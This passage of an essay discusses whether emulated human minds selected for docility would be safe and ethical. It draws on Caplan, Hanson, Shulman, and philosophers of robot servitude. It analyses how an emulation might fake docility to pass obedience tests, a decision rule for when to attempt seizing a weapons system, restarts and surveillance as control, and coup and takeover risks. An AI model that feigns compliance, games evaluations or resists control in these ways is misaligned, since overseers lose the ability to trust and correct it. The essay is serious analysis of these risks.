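Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that tests an em called Emma. OpenMind often deceives her into thinking that she has escaped into the real world, and it offers her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies. It also checks how she behaves after betrayal or bereavement, and puts groups of her copies in closed virtual worlds to see whether they will conspire. The tests on Emma alone take about ten million years of em time, and the tests on groups take about ten billion.

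OpenMind doesn't select a scan to make Emma, but builds her from the averaged brains of thousands of volunteers. Whenever she makes an undesirable choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. An employer who only selects would have to reject a volunteer who failed and try the next one. Both methods have the same weakness, because they keep whichever minds pass the tests, and a mind can pass by being docile or by being good at recognizing tests.

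### An em who suspects a test

Erasing an em's memory of earlier tests doesn't stop her from suspecting the next one, because anyone who volunteered for scanning would probably know that companies test copies and keep only the obedient ones. A volunteer who wanted a billion descendants would have good reason to act meek. Among 1,000 volunteers, about 23 would be docile enough for the employer in the earlier illustration. If another 23 were skilled at pretending to be docile, half of those who passed would be faking, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't separate them from the rest.

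Suppose an em finds what looks like a way to take over a weapons system. She thinks there is a chance *s* that the opportunity is real. Success would be worth *G* to her, and falling for a test would cost her *L*. If a real attempt would succeed, she makes one when

$$s\,G > (1-s)\,L.$$

If owners stage 99 false opportunities for every real one, *s* is 1 per cent, and she will stay quiet unless she values success at more than 99 times what she would lose. Frequent tests can therefore keep a rebellious em in line, but she is still not docile, and her restraint depends on her uncertainty. If something convinces her that the opportunity is 90 per cent likely to be real, she will rebel if she values success at more than a ninth of what she would lose. The threat would also be weakest against ems who don't mind deletion, whom Shulman expects employers to favour, because for them *L* may be close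 to zero.

The owner does have advantages that no human interrogator has had. He can run the same morning a thousand times, changing one detail each time, while the em never learns from her mistakes. Shulman suggests observing the em's software directly, but this would help only if the owner could recognize an intention to deceive.

Whoever selects the scans could also look at how a volunteer behaved before she had any reason to pretend to be docile. If she followed instructions for thirty years, even when it hurt her career, she probably wasn't doing so to get selected, since scanning didn't exist yet. Her record is better evidence than good performance on a test, but it doesn't show what she would do if she had the chance to seize a weapons system.

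### How long a temperament lasts

Even a genuinely docile em might not stay docile. Psychologists have no long-term studies of docility, but their long-term studies of agreeableness give an idea of how much people change.

*When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* found a correlation of 0.70 between students' agreeableness scores four years apart. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* found a correlation of 0.50 for medical students over six years. Correlations are much lower over longer periods that begin in childhood. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) cites research on Hawaiian schoolchildren whose teachers rated them between the ages of 6 and 12. About 40 years later, those ratings correlated at only 0.08 with the adults' own reports of their agreeableness and at 0.19 with interviewers' ratings.

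If a trait has a correlation of *r* between two dates, someone who starts *z* standard deviations above average will, on average, end up *rz* standard deviations above it. The table shows this for a person who starts 3 standard deviations above average in docility, assuming that docility is as stable as agreeableness and follows the normal curve.

| Evidence | Correlation | Expected level afterwards | Chance of still being above 2 |
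|---|---|---|---|
| College students, 4 years | 0.70 | 2.1 | 56% |
| Medical students, 6 years | 0.50 | 1.5 | 28% |
| Hawaiian children, about 40 years | 0.08 to 0.19 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 4 to 7% |

The last row probably makes adults look more changeable than they are. Children are still developing, and a teacher and an interviewer may judge people differently, so the correlation could be lower even if nobody has changed. Harris and colleagues also describe a study of men who took a personality test in middle age, in 1947, and took the same test again in 1977. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. An employer who scanned adults could expect correlations closer to these.

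Harris and colleagues' own study covers the longest period. They traced people whose teachers had rated them at about age 14 on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness, and 174 agreed to take part again at 77. Simple correlations showed no significant stability in any of the six characteristics. A more complex analysis, which allowed for differences between raters, showed some stability in one, steadiness of mood.

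Some of the change might suit employers. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* cites a review of 92 long-term studies, which found that people become more agreeable with age. The medical students' average rose by 0.72 standard deviations in six years, which would lift the table's 1.5 to about 2.2 by first-year standards. But a medical student who becomes kinder needn't become more obedient, and may become less obedient once she has patients to protect.

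An employer's instincts may not help him judge whether an em will stay docile. Most people expect temperament to stay much the same, and they overestimate its stability, according to *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026).

An em running a thousand times faster than a human would live through the four years in the table's first row in about 35 hours of ordinary time. An owner could approve a docile workforce on Monday morning and find it noticeably different by Tuesday night. McCluskey estimates that top em managers would live for millennia between inspections. No study of human personality can show what anyone would be like after a thousand years.

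### Starting again every morning

Restarting ems from a saved state, as Shulman proposes, removes most of this problem and leaves an em working as a claims clerk little time to plot. Reason's reviewer thought that ems' resistance to being ended could be a huge source of conflict, but noted that copies given only enough computing time for their tasks would have little chance to work out how to escape.

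The drawback of always restarting an em from the same scan is that it learns nothing. The short story "Lena" (2021), by the pseudonymous author qntm, illustrates the problem, though as fiction it is not evidence. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about the first person ever scanned. People in the story value his scan because it wakes up calm and willing to work, whereas most others panic. Decades later it still wakes up willing, but it is worth less because it knows nothing that has happened since the scan.

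An employer can keep a clerk em docile by restarting her each morning and giving her a page of new rules. Restarting a manager em would erase the two hundred years' experience of running the company that makes her valuable. Restarting is therefore easiest to use on the ems with the least power and hardest to use on those best placed to lead a revolt.

### The same person in a different situation

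Restarting an em restores her temperament, but the world she wakes up in may have changed, and how far people obey depends heavily on their circumstances. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the early 1960s told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In one standard version, 26 out of 40 volunteers went up to 450 volts. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. Only 4 out of 40 continued to the end when two people secretly working for Milgram refused to go on, and none did when two experimenters gave contradictory orders.

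The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in a study published in 2009. For ethical reasons he stopped everyone after 150 volts. At that point 70 per cent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in the equivalent version of Milgram's experiment, so people hadn't become much less obedient.

Milgram's volunteers were ordinary people, and docile ones would presumably have obeyed more often in every version. But all three conditions that reduced obedience could arise in an em economy. An owner who looks in once every few years of an em's life is more remote than an experimenter giving orders by telephone. If one copy refuses an order in front of the others, they see somebody exactly like themselves refuse. A fast em also has managers, who may give her orders that conflict with the owner's. McCluskey wasn't sure that em managers would act as if they had any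 empathy for humans.

These experiments tested whether people would refuse to hurt someone, which is very different from overthrowing an owner, so they are weak evidence about whether ems would revolt. A docile em that barely remembers its owner may do nothing worse than obey whoever is nearest, and whether that is safe depends on who that person is.

### Obedience to whom?

Shulman described the difficulty in his 2008 Overcoming Bias post, *“Evicting” brain emulations*. Suppose one of Google's server farms houses millions of programmers, all copies of a woman called Alice and all experts in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of someone called Bob offer to do the work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them, which for an em without savings means death. They might go quietly, or they might use politics or violence to get the money to stay alive.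 They could look for allies among the many other ems who expect to be evicted next.

Shulman concluded that the humans who owned the capital would probably lose it unless they could reliably make ems obey even when obeying meant dying. That conclusion supports Caplan, but Shulman also argued that if owners could get whole lineages of ems to accept their own destruction, somebody could use such ems to take over the world.

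Hanson argued that projects seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He could imagine how an economically powerful Stalin might run such a project, and suggested that people agree to avoid that. His argument makes a dictatorship of ems seem less likely only to the extent that ems are less docile than Caplan expects.

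People who refuse orders have often obstructed attempts to seize power. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers who will fire on their neighbours and clerks who will process the arrests, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. An owner with a million docile ems would not have to worry about such refusals or warnings. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the same argument about other kinds of AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), warning that a small group could seize power with AI systems loyal to it because it would no longer need many people to cooperate.

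Shulman warns that a police force of identical copies could sustain a permanent totalitarian state, and he cites Caplan's own 2008 essay on such dangers, *The Totalitarian Threat*. Caplan doesn't explain in his five steps what would stop one of the very rich owners from wanting to rule the others. Jan Mikkelsen, a reader of Caplan's July post, compared such owners to the god-kings of early civilizations and asked what would restrain them. Bradley and Saad's story ends with OpenMind preparing special editions of Emma for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

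The two risks can be of similar size. Suppose docility cuts the yearly risk of revolt from 30 per cent, Hanson's upper limit, to 1 per cent. If 200 people each own enough ems to attempt a takeover, and each has an independent 0.2 per cent chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is

$$1 - 0.998^{200} \approx 0.33.$$

These numbers are invented, and many attempts would fail because the other owners also have docile ems who would fight for them just as readily. A world with 200 evenly matched owners might be fairly stable. If one owner held more ems than all the others combined, he might not need to fight. Even under a dictator, humanity would probably survive rather than be exterminated. Still, anyone who chose docility to make humans safe would want to know how many owners there were and what they were like, and Caplan says little about either.

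Hanson instead bases his hope for humanity on the legal and financial systems that ems and humans would share, and on direct social ties between them, which he mentions in a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib. Ems who owned property would have a reason to defend those systems against an ambitious owner of ems as well as against other ems. Caplan's ems own nothing, so they would lack that reason, and because they do as they are told, they couldn't be relied on to act on it even if they had it.

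An owner could try to find people who would obey him in everything except an attempt to seize power. Ines, the stubborn pharmacist, might make a police officer of that kind. But she would have to decide for herself which orders were part of such an attempt, and she could be wrong, or could persuade her copies to act against a lawful government.

### Whoever controls the computer

Docile ems might also obey a thief. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) closely link the danger of emulation to computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners of computing time can enforce their property rights, but more likely to destabilize relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal.

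An em's temperament would affect how easily a thief could use it. Someone who stole a million copies of Ines would have to persuade or coerce them to work for him, and they would try to raise the alarm, whereas a million purely docile ems might simply follow his instructions. Loyalty to the rightful owner would help, but a thief who controlled everything the ems saw could pretend to be that owner, using the same deceptions that make it possible to test an em's obedience.

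Eckersley and Sandberg also conclude, more tentatively, that openly published methods and software would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, and perhaps more dangerous if they can't. Openness would probably spread ems among more owners, which matters more if the ems never refuse an order. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. An owner is more likely to notice that his workforce has changed if the ems live through ten years in each human year than if they live through a thousand.

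### Using ems to build safe AI

Some people want trustworthy ems for a different purpose, to work out how to build other kinds of AI safely. Salamon presents this idea in the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Salamon thinks that most goals such a machine might have would lead it to rearrange the world in ways that killed us. Ems, by contrast, start out with human values, so we know relatively well what to expect from them.

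Docile ems could also provide time to design safety measures. Salamon says the United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building the atomic bomb. If a country had a similar lead in emulation and could run its ems a thousand times faster than humans, they would have four thousand years of em time for this work. Ordinary computers would seem a thousand times slower to these researchers, so they could more easily keep track of any AI programs they were experimenting with. To keep the researchers predictable, the project could test each one repeatedly from the same saved state and give them carefully defined roles. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether someone is watching them, and calls the picture dystopian.

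Docility would help with some of the problems of running a project staffed by ems. The project would run more smoothly if the ems didn't object to being restarted, constantly watched and told what to work on. The people running it would also worry less that the ems might use what they were building to take power.

But the research itself needs judgement. Suppose the head of the project, afraid that a rival is catching up, orders the team to switch on a system that one researcher believes is unsafe. If she is docile, she will switch it on, perhaps after giving a warning. The four-thousand-year lead was meant to keep the team from cutting corners under that kind of pressure, and it takes somebody like Ines to refuse. Shulman himself advises selecting and cultivating benevolent ems, which is different from choosing obedient ones, because a benevolent researcher might disobey out of concern for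 humanity.

Judgement is harder to test for than obedience. An employer can test whether an em obeys by giving her an order, but to test whether she can recognize an unsafe design, he needs designs whose dangers he already understands, and she might do well on all of those and still miss a new one. A project might therefore use docile ems for routine experiments and checking, and give a few ems with good judgement the power to stop the work. Those few would have to come from several scans so that they didn't share blind spots.

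The long lead also gives the ems' values more time to drift. Four thousand years is a hundred careers of forty years each, far longer than psychologists have tracked anyone. If the project restarted everyone every four years to keep their values stable, it would need a thousand restarts, and each new team would have to learn from its predecessors' notes. A team that had gone wrong could mislead all the later teams through those notes, even though each restart restored the ems' original temperaments.

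Salamon is least certain whether anyone could make ems arrive first. Faster computers, better brain imaging and a better understanding of neurons would bring emulation closer, but would also speed up work on AI modelled loosely on the brain, which might be less safe. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a discussion in which Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene were less worried. They concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily reveal much that AI researchers could use. A team can copy a brain's wiring without discovering the principles behind it, though it would have strong reason to look for them if it struggled to make the copy work.

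In any case, AGI now looks likely to arrive before ems, which counts against Salamon's plan. The Allen Institute puts human emulation a few decades away. For ems to come first in their scenario, Bradley and Saad had to imagine a series of AI catastrophes in the 2030s, a worldwide ban on more advanced systems, and a wait until 2080.

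## Whether it is good to choose minds that obey

Even if docile ems kept humanity rich and safe, making them might be wrong. That depends partly on whether ems are conscious. Suppose first that they are, and that their lives matter as much as anyone else's.

Philosophers have debated a closely related subject, willing servitude, in which a mind serves others willingly because somebody designed or selected it to want to. They write mostly about AI designed from scratch. An em is copied from a person who already had a character and a life and who may have agreed to the copying, so only some of the philosophers' arguments apply to it.

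### A robot that loves laundry

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that it is permissible to build robots that are as intelligent as humans and designed to want to do jobs humans find unpleasant. One of his examples is a robot that enjoys clean laundry so much that it comes to your home hoping to wash some. He grants that the robot would be a person, that nobody can own a person, and that enslaving one is wrong. But he takes slavery to mean forcing someone to work against her will, and this robot wants to work. If it reasoned itself out of wanting to do laundry, it would be free to leave.

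In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen approaches the same case in steps, imagining a machine called the Person-o-Matic that makes people to order. One button combines a couple's DNA and produces an ordinary baby, which seems no worse than existing fertility treatments. Another produces a child who will enjoy vegetables or mathematics more than most people do, which parents already work hard to bring about. A later button produces someone whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy. If it is acceptable to create a person who longs to sculpt, Petersen can't see why it would be wrong to create one who longs just as strongly to do laundry.

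The obvious objection is that the launderer's makers have taken away her freedom. Petersen replies that evolution might produce a person with unusual desires, and nobody would call that person unfree. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact physical duplicate of the same person. Anyone who thinks the evolved person is free and the duplicate isn't must believe that freedom depends on how a person came to exist, since the two differ in no other way.

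He also denies that the launderer is a mere tool. The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to use people merely as means. But customers use a shopkeeper as a means without wronging her, because she is pursuing her own ends. A launderer who loves laundry is also pursuing his own ends.

Petersen's defence wouldn't cover most of what Caplan predicts, since Caplan's owners hold their workers as property and threaten them with pain. It doesn't clearly cover docility either. The launderer wants clean clothes, whereas a docile clerk might want to be in his garden and fill in forms only because somebody told him to. Petersen says he isn't defending servitude if it has to include something unpleasant for the servant, and a docile em's work would often be unpleasant for the em.

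Two of Petersen's replies also don't work for ems. He warns critics not to assume that a robot would find laundry dull just because humans do. But an em has its original's tastes, so work that would bore Ines, the pharmacist who refuses dangerous orders, will bore her copies too. He also considers a view he associates with Aristotle, that humans have a particular way of living well and it is wrong to engineer them away from it. He says this is no objection to laundry robots because robots have no natural way of life. But if humans need friendship and play to live well, a copy of a human mind presumably needs them too.

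To satisfy Petersen, an employer would look for people who love the work rather than people who obey. Somebody who loves processing insurance claims may be hard to find, but the employer needs only one, since the emulation can be copied.

### The cow that wants to be eaten

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) answer Petersen with a scene based on a Douglas Adams novel. An intelligent, talkative cow comes to a restaurant table, recommends its own rump, and takes offence when a diner orders salad. The cow wants to become steak and the other diners want to eat it, so on Petersen's reasoning it is hard to see what is wrong.

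Schwitzgebel and Garza think the cow that wants to be eaten lacks self-respect, because it would give up its life for an ordinary meal even though its life is worth as much as a diner's. They blame its makers for this, and propose that any AI with the moral standing of a person should have a proper sense of its own worth. Robo-Jeeves, an imaginary butler, lacks that sense. He would die to prevent a 1 per cent chance of his owner's death, and he endorses whatever political views his owner holds. If his owner foolishly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves must share those preferences.

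Schwitzgebel and Garza's objection seems to fit docile ems well, but its force depends on why an em accepts a loss to herself. If Ines accepts a nightly reset because she expects to live on as tomorrow's copy, she thinks she is giving up very little, and she does it for her patients. Schwitzgebel and Garza admire some people who sacrifice even their lives for a great enough cause. A docile pharmacist who believes that a reset is death, and accepts it because it suits her manager's schedule, is much more like the cow.

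Petersen could reply that many people think too little of themselves, and that nobody considers it wrong for them to exist. That's true, but nobody brings them into the world for that trait, whereas an employer who copies someone because of it creates a million more people who have it.

### Desires that belong to somebody else

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) imagines servants who are as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never do anything immoral, could leave at any time and want only to serve. He argues that making them would still impair their autonomy, which he understands as governing oneself instead of having one's actions and desires imposed from outside.

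One of Bales's reasons is that the servants' desires all derive from someone else's. They want to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. He compares them to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Unlike the servants, she still has some wishes of her own.

Petersen pointed out that breeders designed Labradors to enjoy fetching, and that nobody thinks this wrongs the dogs. Bales replies that a Labrador often wants to keep fetching long after its owner has had enough, so its desire doesn't just reflect its owner's. By the same reasoning, a bookkeeper who loves tidy accounts might stay late to correct an error that her manager told her to ignore. She would then be more autonomous than a docile colleague but less convenient to employ.

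Bales also thinks the origin of a desire matters. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Ann is a hardworking graduate student and Beth is not, until Beth's dean hypnotizes her into being like Ann. The two now have much the same character, but only Beth has lost autonomy. Petersen could agree about Beth, since she already existed and had other wishes. He and Bales disagree about people who never had other wishes to override.

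Bales answers that a maker who shapes another mind to serve his own desires shows no respect for it as an agent. Parents also influence what their children want, but they don't usually have children in order to own tools. This difference explains why designing a servant seems worse than raising a child. The argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that a person's freedom depends only on what she is like now. Bales openly assumes, without trying to settle the matter, that it also depends on her history and her relations with other people.

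Schwitzgebel and Garza use two space probes to illustrate why a mind's history matters. Sun Probe is a conscious machine whose first act is to dive joyfully into the Sun on a scientific mission that will destroy it. A second probe grows up with loving robot parents, goes to school, considers other careers and eventually chooses the same mission for the same reasons. At the end, the two may differ only in their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the second probe chose more freely because, unlike Sun Probe, it had a long opportunity to consider other values.

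### What an em has that a designed servant lacks

A docile em looks more like the second probe. If an employer copies Tomas, the claims assessor who never argues, the copies remember his childhood and the jobs he turned down. Their wishes aren't all derivative, since some copies might like to go fishing. Objections that depend on a servant having no past and no other desires therefore don't apply to them.

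Bales also made several assumptions in favour of servitude, though, and a docile em might not satisfy those either.

| Bales's servants | Ems chosen for docility |
|---|---|
| Want only to serve | Keep their original's other wishes, which work may frustrate |
| Enjoy serving | May only put up with it |
| Never do wrong when they serve | Might release a dangerous dose if told to |
| Could leave at any time | Could leave only if the law and their owner allow it |
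| Began life wanting to serve | Remember the life that made their original docile |

An employer who only selects hasn't made anyone docile. A basketball coach who picks tall players gets a tall team without making anyone taller. Similarly, the employer's choice explains why a million docile ems exist, but Tomas and his copies are docile because of the life he has lived. This weakens the charge that the employer imposed the ems' desires on them. It doesn't answer Bales's complaint about disrespect, because the employer still creates a million ems for their obedience.

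Tomas may have learned to obey from a father who beat him. An employer who copies Tomas didn't beat him, but profits from the beatings with every copy and has a reason to look for other people with similar childhoods.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that anyone able to reflect on her values should have time to reconsider them and be able to change her mind. Tomas had that opportunity all his life, but his copies have it only while they keep running. Agreeableness can change a good deal in a few years, so a man who is docile at 40 might be much less so at 50. If the company resets Tomas's copies every morning to keep them docile, none of them will ever reach that age. Resetting may therefore limit an em's freedom more than choosing a docile scan does.

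Raising the copies of a scanned child to be obedient is closer to design, because the child has had little time to form her own values. Altering an adult is worse still, because it overrides wishes she already has. Petersen calls such changes uncontroversially wrong, and an example would be the hospital altering Ines so that she enjoyed releasing dangerous doses. So an employer who wants obedience does less wrong by copying someone who is already obedient than by altering someone who isn't.

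### One signature and a million workers

Suppose Ines signs a contract before her scan saying that her copies will work for the hospital and may not resign. Each copy wakes up remembering that she signed it. One could argue that the promise is the copy's too, because a promise Ines makes on Monday is still hers on Tuesday, and a copy has the memories and character Ines would have had on Tuesday.

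But the contract separates the person who benefits from the people who do the work. Ines gets the fee if scanning is harmless, and her children get it if scanning is fatal, but in either case a million other people do the work. Someone who signs an ordinary employment contract does the work herself and can usually resign if she regrets it.

IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* defends consenting on behalf of a digital mind that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can agree to be born, so somebody else has to agree for them, as parents do implicitly and as an ethics committee could do for a digital mind. This is acceptable only if whoever consents has the new mind's best interests at heart. An employer looking for cheap labour would not meet that condition, and the person scanned might not either.

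Whether Ines would pass may depend on what she expects to happen to her. If she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as any of the million copies or as the woman who goes home, she has a million times as much reason to worry about the pharmacy as about the fee. If she thinks of the copies as strangers, she might accept a low fee for them. A hospital that wanted meaningful consent would look for volunteers who identify with their copies, and would let those volunteers take legal advice before signing.

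It's also hard to say what Ines would be agreeing to. A surgeon can tell a patient the risks of an operation, but nobody could tell Ines what her copies might be doing in a thousand years of em time. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveys the ethical issues in creating and using human emulations, and Gizmodo describes a talk in which Sandberg raised several that a consent form would have to cover. A company could erase or edit an emulation in an instant, and a pirate could copy it illegally. Sandberg also asked whether emulations should have a right to run at the same speed as humans, so that they can take part in ordinary society.

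Even well-informed consent would leave a problem of scale. Suppose her agreement makes it 99 per cent likely that any given copy would still agree. Among a million copies, the expected number of objectors is 10,000. If the copies decide independently, about that many will object, and the hospital can let them go. If they all think alike, there is a 99 per cent chance that none objects and a 1 per cent chance that all do, which would leave the hospital holding a million people to a promise that none of them accepts. Letting copies resign deals with both possibilities better than any advance consent could.

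The right to resign gives little protection to someone who does as he is told. If a manager asks a copy of Tomas whether he wants to carry on, the copy may say yes because he can tell the manager wants him to. The em he was copied from may have consented for the same reason. The philosopher Chomanski examines the ethical problems that arise because emulations will probably be vulnerable. Docile emulations would be worse than most at protecting themselves.

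A law could make leaving the default by ending an em's job each month unless he asked an independent official to renew it. He would then need some initiative to stay rather than to leave. This wouldn't help if his manager ordered him to ask, or if his only alternative to the job was deletion.

### Lives that replace other lives

The employer might say that Tomas's copies have nothing to complain about, since they would never have lived if the employer had copied Ines instead. This is an example of the non-identity problem, which arises when a choice affects who will exist as well as how well they will live. Someone with a life worth living can't say that such a choice made her worse off, because without it she wouldn't have existed.

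Suppose the company has hardware for a million ems. Copies of Ines would insist on decent hours, and their lives would each score 80 on a wellbeing scale where 0 is a life barely worth living. Copies of Tomas would accept worse conditions and score 60. Choosing Tomas would make total wellbeing 20 million points lower but harm no one, because the copies of Tomas would be glad to be alive and the copies of Ines would never exist.

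Petersen accepts that a choice like this might be wrong even though it harms nobody. He distinguishes it from adding a life to the world without replacing a better one, which he thinks is permissible as long as the life is worth living. Otherwise, he says, every dolphin birth would make the world slightly worse. His defence of the laundry robot depends on this distinction, because he wants to allow that laundry may make for a less fulfilling life than sculpture.

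In an em economy it wouldn't always be clear whether copying Tomas replaces better lives or adds new ones. The company's hardware could run either Tomas or Ines, so choosing him replaces lives that would have gone better. But if the company couldn't make a profit with Ines and would have left the hardware idle, copying Tomas adds lives. When free ems can earn enough to cover their running costs, Petersen's argument supports creating docile ones less than he might wish.

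The number of copies also matters. If the savings from docility let the company run 1.4 million copies of Tomas instead of a million copies of Ines, total wellbeing is 84 million points instead of 80 million, although the average em is worse off. Someone who cares only about the total should prefer Tomas. By the same standard, she should also prefer an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Petersen cites this puzzle but doesn't claim to solve it.

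The score of 60 is also an assumption. Agreeable people tend to be more satisfied with their lives, so docile ems might be happier than stubborn ones in the same job. If they were, their wellbeing would be a reason to choose them, and only the objections about self-respect and autonomy would remain.

Bales rejects the principle that an act can be wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room may do her no harm and still act wrongly. Bales also cites a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child in order to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly even if the child's life is worth living. An employer who starts an em in order to own it seems very much like that couple, though much less so if the employer lets the em resign.

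The non-identity problem also gives employers only limited protection. It applies to the choice between Tomas and Ines, but the employer also decides how to treat the one he copies. He can start the same scan with or without a right to resign, and with or without holidays. If the same em would exist either way, as is natural to think, a copy given the worse terms can complain that the employer made it worse off. The employer also can't answer that the em ought to be grateful for existing. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people who create a mind probably owe it more than they owe a stranger.

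### A life of work

How well an em's life goes also depends on what work is worth to the person doing it. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson complains that Alexander values leisure over work, as Hanson thinks foragers did, and so gives too little weight to growth in people's numbers, comfort and lifespan. Alexander can't see what the single-minded ems he describes would use consciousness for. Hanson replies that the people we most respect today tend to be workaholics, so it would be strange to find no value in ems who live the same way. He claims less expertise on this question than on what ems would do.

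His reply fairly answers anyone who thinks a life needs plenty of leisure to be worth living. Ines works seventy hours a week and would be miserable if somebody made her stop. But admiration for a surgeon is better evidence that her work is valuable than that it is good for her. People may admire her for the lives she saves without thinking that her own life has gone well, and her family might think it has not.

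This doesn't justify docile lives either. The workaholics people admire have usually chosen their work and fought for the chance to do it their way, whereas Tomas works long hours because his manager wants him to. Hanson doesn't need to defend Tomas, since he expects the most productive ems to be more like Ines. But if Caplan is right that employers would copy docile people instead, even someone who shares Hanson's high opinion of work could think the em economy was full of the wrong kind of worker.

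Petersen discusses a test that might help, based on the philosopher John Stuart Mill's view that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. With ems, one could test this properly by giving one copy a year of leisure and then a year of work, giving another copy the same two years in the opposite order, and asking both which year they preferred. The answer would hold only for the person they were copied from, but an employer could run the test on many volunteers and copy somebody who preferred the work. That preference would be a better reason for choosing a scan than docility, because it concerns what the em wants for herself.

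Hanson's view of work also has to account for ems who exist only for an afternoon. If a copy of Ines wakes up rested, checks prescriptions for four hours and then ends, she has no time to build anything or enjoy what she has earned. But she remembers a full life, and may see her shift as a small part of a life that other copies will continue. Someone who sees each copy as a separate person would think that a life spent checking prescriptions for four hours is a poor one.

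### Being wrong about consciousness

Caplan and Hanson lean opposite ways on whether ems would be conscious. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan complains that Hanson's whole analysis treats ems as fully human. He thinks a really undecided author would have given about half of the book to the lives of biological humans, and estimates that Hanson gave them about 2 per cent.

If Caplan is wrong and ems are conscious, his "great outcome" is an immense population of slaves. He could ask for them to be treated more kindly, but he couldn't recommend replacing the docile ems with people who would stand up for themselves, because he thinks ems with ordinary human temperaments would probably turn on humanity. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that an AI free to reject its makers' values might pose more risk to humans, and suggest it may be wise never to create one. Caplan might have to agree with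 them and stop hoping for the em era.

If Hanson is wrong and ems feel nothing, the victims would instead be the first volunteers, who would die when they were scanned and leave no conscious copy. He told Caplan that he would rate the em era almost as highly if biological humans died out a year into it. Without conscious ems, that future contains one more year of human life, followed by a busy economy in which nobody is conscious. It would be hard for him to keep rating it above a future in which humans never develop AI and die out naturally.

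The philosophers' objections to servitude mostly disappear if ems feel nothing. Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that only a being with at least the potential for conscious experience can have the moral standing of a person, so an unconscious em would have no self to respect. Protecting it would also be a mistake, possibly a terrible one. They imagine a fire in which rescuers save six robots and let five people die, then learn that the robots never felt anything.

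One remaining objection would be that commanding obedient ems might make people callous towards each other. Petersen doubts that laundry robots would have this effect, because a robot that looked like a laundry bin wouldn't remind anyone of a human. This reply doesn't work for ems, because an em talks, jokes and worries like the person it came from. The effect might still be small, since most ems would probably spend their time with other ems and rarely meet a human.

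People will have to decide how to treat ems before anybody knows whether they are conscious. Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real animals. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he once switched off his office computer and wondered whether he had killed the neural network on it. He decided that it was simpler than the bacteria under his shoes, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about. A human em would be as complex as anything people already care about.

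A small probability can be enough to justify decent treatment. Let *p* be the chance that ems are conscious, *H* the harm that decent treatment would spare a conscious em each year, and *C* the yearly cost of providing it, with both measured in money. Decent treatment is worthwhile when

$$p\,H > C.$$

If sparing an em from slavery costs 100 a year and there is a 1 per cent chance that ems can feel, the expense is justified only if sparing somebody a year of slavery is worth more than 10,000. Most people would presumably value it much more highly, so Caplan would have to be extremely confident that ems feel nothing for the calculation to favour him.

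Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend not creating minds whose moral standing is unclear, and more generally avoiding anything that would be heinous according to a moral theory with a serious following among informed people. They think caution makes sense partly because people probably won't need to create such minds, and nothing too terrible would happen if they held back. That may be less true of ems. If Shulman is right that em economies could double within weeks, a country that held back might soon be at the mercy of one that hadn't.

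It would be hard to test whether an em is conscious, since it will behave like a conscious person either way. Docility would make this harder, because people usually find out whether someone is suffering by asking, and a docile em might give whatever answer its owner preferred. An owner who wanted to believe that his workers felt nothing could tell a million copies of Tomas to say so, and they all would.
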